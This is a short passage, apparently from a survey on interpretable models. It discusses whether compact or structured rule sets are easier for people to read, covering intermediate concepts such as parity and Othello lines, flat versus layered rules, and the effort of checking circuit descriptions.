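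Even a faithful and compact rule set may be hard to read. Each method here is designed to produce few weights, rules or components, but in crowdsourced experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues, people generally didn't find shorter rules more plausible. A logically unnecessary condition may still help a reader recognise what the rule is about. The participants judged only single rules, so the experiments don't show that people would understand a structured rule set less well than a flat one.

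Structure saves space by naming intermediate concepts, and some are easier to name than others. In a parity function, one concept might be "an odd number of x3, x4 and x5 are on". In Othello, it might be "a line of capturable pieces starts here". But the shorter formula from Beck and Fürnkranz depends on "b and i, or c, or j", which has no obvious meaning beyond its definition. A reader has to either remember that definition or substitute it back in, which restores the longer formula.

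Perreault and colleagues chose flat rules partly for this reason and partly because deeper logical networks are difficult to train. They argue that concepts in later layers are harder to interpret because they depend less directly on the inputs. Flat rules avoid this problem, but for a concept like parity they are exponentially longer than layered ones.

Checking intermediate concepts can also take more work than expected. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. That time included testing whether their descriptions of the nodes were right.
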